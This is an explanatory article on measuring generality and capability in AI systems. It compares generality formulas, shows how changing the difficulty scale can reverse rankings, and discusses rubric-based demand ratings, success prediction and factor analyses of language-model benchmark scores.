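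Both scales count as intrinsic because they come from the flowers, not from the 419 classifiers' results. But each reflects a particular way of solving the problem. A flower surrounded by another species is hard for a program that classifies by similarity, and one deep in the tree takes many steps for a program that applies one test at a time. The metric doesn't determine which scale should define a flower's difficulty.

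Changing only the units of difficulty can also reverse a generality ranking, even when the items stay in the same order. Suppose one agent passes everything up to difficulty 1, and its success then falls in a straight line to zero at 3. A stronger agent passes everything up to 8, and its success then falls in a straight line to zero at 12. Their spreads are 0.58 and 1.15, so the weaker agent counts as more general. Now suppose the tester replaces each difficulty with its natural logarithm, starting from items of difficulty 1. Each agent still passes and fails the same items, but the spreads become 0.31 and 0.12, so the stronger agent counts as more general.

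Normalising does not solve this. If the scale ends at 12 and γ is calculated without the square root, the weaker agent has a γ of 0.98 and the stronger one 0.93. Taking logarithms reverses the order, changing the values to 0.92 and 0.97.

Capability rankings can change in the same way. An agent that passes every item up to difficulty 5 and nothing more has a capability of 5, while one that passes every item up to 3 and half the items between 3 and 8 has a capability of 5.5. On the logarithmic scale, the first agent has the higher capability, at 1.61 compared with 1.59.

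In the 2018 report, Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that a logarithmic scale changes the area under the curve, and prefers scales whose units can be added together. The number of scents to remember is such a scale, since each scent is one more thing to store. Levin's Kt is a less clear case, because it already contains a logarithm and each additional unit roughly doubles the time a systematic search would need to find the answer. Measuring the letter series by search time instead would greatly stretch the hard end of the scale, and could change which people and programs count as general.

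## Where does the metric stand in the wider work on measuring AI?

The 2021 metric grew out of more than twenty years of work by Hernández-Orallo on tests that take difficulty into account. In 1998 he and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test, a set of letter series that measures the difficulty of each series by its Levin's Kt complexity rather than by how many people fail it. His book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) extended the approach to people, other animals and machines. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo cite the book for the view that generality makes sense only in relation to difficulty.

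Hernández-Orallo also looked for generality in groups of agents. A 2016 conference paper examined whether Spearman's law of diminishing returns, which predicts weaker correlations between tasks among the more able, applies to artificial agents. In his 2019 paper, he tested the law by comparing more and less able agents in two settings: a 2015 competition in which programs played many different video games, and an artificial world where simple programs interacted with cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Neither setting showed the predicted pattern, and the results did not clearly support the opposite pattern either.

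In 2020 Burden and Hernández-Orallo applied the idea to the risks of AI. They treat capability, generality and control as three separate factors in risk, each of which a system can have to a different degree. Other discussions of safety often contrast narrow systems with general ones, or today's systems with a future superintelligence. Control is their measure of consistency, so a program that did the same harmful thing every time would be unsafe but have high control.

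### Two other formulas for generality

Because item response theory uses more parameters to describe an item than to describe a test-taker, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo proposed generality in their 2018 paper as the test-taker's counterpart to an item's discrimination. Discrimination is how sharply an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

Discrimination can be negative, which means that weaker agents do better on the item. In their Atari data, *Tennis* had the highest difficulty of any game but a slightly negative discrimination, possibly because a program can avoid heavy losses by never serving. An agent can be odd in the same way if it does better on hard games than on easy ones, and a measure of generality should detect this. Their formula was:

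generality = 1 / Σ σ<sub>*h*</sub>²

Here σ<sub>*h*</sub> is the standard deviation of the agent's scores on items of difficulty *h*, and the sum runs over the difficulty levels. An agent with a perfect step scores the same on every item within a level, so the sum is zero and generality is infinite.

The 2018 formula does not depend on which difficulty levels an agent passes. An agent that fails every item up to difficulty 5 and passes every harder one has no variation within any level, so it also gets infinite generality. An agent that passed every second level and failed the rest would get the same result. The 2021 formula gives the first agent a normalised generality of −1, the lowest possible value.

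The usual item response models rule out this problem by assuming that success always falls as difficulty rises. Under that assumption, an agent that passes either all or none of the tasks at each difficulty level must have a step-shaped curve, unless it passes or fails every task. Real agents may not fit the assumption.

Dhar and colleagues changed the formula in another way. They argue that researchers should measure how generally a language model performs instead of asking whether it is "intelligent". They note as evidence that models with better scores on ARC, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, do not necessarily rank higher on LMArena, where people vote on which model's answer they prefer. Like the 2021 paper, they argue that an average score is not enough, because two models with the same average could perform very differently if the mix of tasks changed.

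That argument supports the 2021 metric, which they adopt and credit to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But they write the squared spread as:

*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

Here *h̄* is the average difficulty of the agent's successes. The formula measures how far the successes lie from their average, while the 2021 formula measures how far the agent is from having passed the easiest items first. For a perfect step at difficulty *a*, the average is *a*/2 and the integral is *a*³/12, so the spread is zero only for an agent with no capability. The spread is 3.23 for a step at 5 and 6.53 for a step at 8, so the more capable agent counts as less than half as general, although both are perfectly general under the original definition.

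The table compares the generality of four agents under the three formulas, on a scale from 0 to 10 with ten difficulty levels.

| The agent's success | 2018 formula | 2021 formula | 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything up to 5 and nothing above | infinite | infinite | 0.310 |
| Passes everything up to 8 and nothing above | infinite | infinite | 0.153 |
| Passes 50% at every difficulty | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
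| Fails everything up to 5 and passes everything above | infinite | 0.141 | 0.310 |

The 2025 formula ranks the agent that passes half the items at every difficulty slightly above the one with a perfect step at 8. It also gives the same value to an agent that passes only the easier half of the items and one that passes only the harder half, because both sets of successes span five units of difficulty. Dividing the integral by the agent's capability would not help, since a perfect step would then have a squared spread of *a*²/12.

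Restoring the original formula would fix these problems and leave the argument about averages intact. The paper would still have a second inconsistency, because Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's average performance across tasks before rejecting that kind of measure.

### Rating what an item demands

The 2021 paper could measure a maze's difficulty by its size, but it had no such scale for Atari games. The problem is harder with language models, because the same model may answer chemistry questions, do arithmetic and interpret stories. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of scales that apply to all of these tasks. Its authors include Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and Cheke, and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

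The method uses 18 rubrics, each a written guide for rating one demand that an item makes. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example items for each. In one classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble without Sally seeing, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle may be at level 4 for understanding other minds but at level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

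GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the items and reached a consensus. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the consensus averaged 0.86 across the rubrics.

An item's rating depends on the item and the rubric, not on how the tested models performed, so adding other models to the study would not change it. The mix of items also affects a model's ability less than it affects the percentage of items the model gets right. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, got 62% of one set of science items right and had an ability of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the hardest items 500 times would lower that percentage below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

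The levels are still defined partly by human ability, though they don't depend on the AI systems being tested. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues place an item at level *l* if a sample of 10<sup>*l*</sup> people would have more than a 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. This means roughly a quarter of people would get a level 1 item right, and 3 in 1,000 a level 3 item. The scale is also logarithmic, and changing its units can change how agents rank in capability and generality.

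Most items make several demands at once, so a model may fail a chemistry question because of the reasoning it requires. To isolate one demand, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items at each level for which no other demand is rated higher. They fit an S-shaped agent characteristic curve to the model's success rates on these items. The model's ability is the area under this curve, as in the 2021 definition of capability, and is usually close to the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Each model's profile consists of 18 such abilities.

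The researchers profiled 15 language models, all released by early 2025. Larger models did better mainly on knowledge. Models that reason step by step before answering did better on logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is based on only about 300 test items. In the two model families that could be compared by size, the largest model was only marginally better than the second largest.

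The profiles contain ability levels but no measure of generality. One could calculate a spread from the slope of each fitted curve, but the paper discusses steepness only qualitatively, as a sign of how well a demand predicts success. For example, the curves for attention are steep, while those for knowledge of social science are flatter. The supplement mentions that the profiles could be used to study generality separately from capability.

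Spreads calculated from these curves would need careful interpretation. The fitting method makes every curve fall, so it would hide cases where a model does better on hard items than on easy ones. It also assumes zero success at an imaginary level 20 and gives this assumption half the total weight in the fit, which affects the slope. Averaging the curves for different demands would have the same effect as pooling different people. A model whose curve is a perfect step for each demand, but at different levels, would no longer look perfectly general.

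### Predicting success on new items

If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should predict which items a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a separate predictor for each language model. Each predictor estimated the model's chance of success on an item from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared this approach with two predictors that work from the question's text. One uses word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and the other is a version of Llama fine-tuned to predict success.

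The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. The figures are averages from the 2025 preprint, weighted toward the more accurate models.

| Predictor | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
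| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings had no advantage over the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they held up better on new ones. Their probability estimates were also more accurate. On new benchmarks, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

Prediction was less reliable for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very difficult items.

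Good predictions are only partial evidence that the ability scales are right. Zhou and colleagues report in their supplement that a predictor did fairly well using only an item's unusualness, length and guessability, none of which is a cognitive ability or a field of knowledge.

### Generality as breadth

Many researchers use "general" for systems that work in many domains. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed levels of artificial general intelligence based on performance and breadth. Performance runs from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and Zhou and colleagues note that these levels use percentiles of the human population. A chess program can be superhuman but narrow, while a chatbot can be broad but only "Emerging". Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also grade the generality of AI agents by the range of tasks and domains they can handle.

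From this point of view, the 2021 metric has a weakness, because it measures how completely an agent covers the easy part of a set of tasks but not how broad that set is. An agent that solves every maze up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it has infinite generality on a maze test, even if it can do nothing else.

A tester can respond by including more domains, but this requires a difficulty scale that covers all of them and a decision about how much each should count. Rubrics help with the scale but not with the weighting. In the battery of 16,108 items, most benchmarks require neither spatial reasoning nor an understanding of other minds, so a generality score based on all the items would barely reflect a weakness in either.

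Measures of breadth also don't capture whether a system fails only on hard items. A system could outperform the median person in every domain, and so count as broad, yet still fail some of the easiest items in each. Its curve would be flatter than that of a system that failed only hard items.

### Generality as correlation

A third approach is to look for generality in the correlations between tests, as psychologists do with the *g* factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected the published scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks. He treated the models as test-takers and calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that explains the most variance between models.

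On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, this component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. Krakauer interprets this to mean that models improved in step while every laboratory was building larger versions of the same design, and diverged once laboratories began to specialise in reasoning, coding and tool use.

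The 64% figure is weak evidence because, as Krakauer acknowledges, four models are too few for a statistical test on four benchmarks. A firmer comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models from each of two periods. The share fell from 92% in the first period to 77% among models released between April and September 2024. A single common factor was statistically significant in both periods, and no second factor was significant in any analysis that allowed a test.

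When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods on the original four benchmarks, the share stayed above 90%. He attributes this partly to time, since later models are better at almost everything. Removing the time trend from the five-benchmark data lowered the share from 90% to 77%.

Rising scores could also explain the decline, without any specialisation. Average performance rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods in the firmer comparison. As in tests of Spearman's law, scores near the maximum have less room to differ, which can weaken correlations even if no model has specialised.

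The results also depend on which models are included. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the five-benchmark data rotated the first component by 5.6 degrees, whereas removing a single model rotated it by 1.9 degrees on average. Zhou and colleagues cite two factor analyses of language models, published only months apart, that found three factors and one factor respectively. They think the most likely reason is that the analyses used different samples of models.

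Individual generality can produce a positive correlation between tests, but such a correlation does not imply individual generality. Suppose every agent has a perfect step on the same difficulty scale, meaning that it passes every item up to some difficulty and fails every harder one. The more capable of any two agents then passes every item the other passes, so it scores at least as high on every test. Scores on any two tests are therefore positively correlated across agents, provided that they vary on each test.

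For example, take three fully general agents with capabilities of 3, 5 and 8. One test has items at difficulties 2, 4, 6 and 7, on which the agents score 1, 2 and 4. Another has items at difficulties 1, 4, 4.5 and 9, on which they score 1, 3 and 3. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.76, which is below 1 only because the tests separate the agents at different points on the difficulty scale.

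The reverse does not hold. Tests can correlate strongly when agents have level curves, but also when agents share the same gaps. Suppose no agent can do a quarter of the items at every difficulty in every test, perhaps because all the agents learned from similar data. Each agent passes the other items up to its own limit. The tests will still correlate positively, because agents with higher limits do better on all of them, but every agent fails a quarter of the easiest items. An agent with a limit of 8 would have a spread of 3.46, compared with zero if it had no gaps.

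The first component can therefore be strong even when every model has gaps, and it can weaken even when each model has become more general. To find out how general each model is, a tester would have to plot its success against difficulty.
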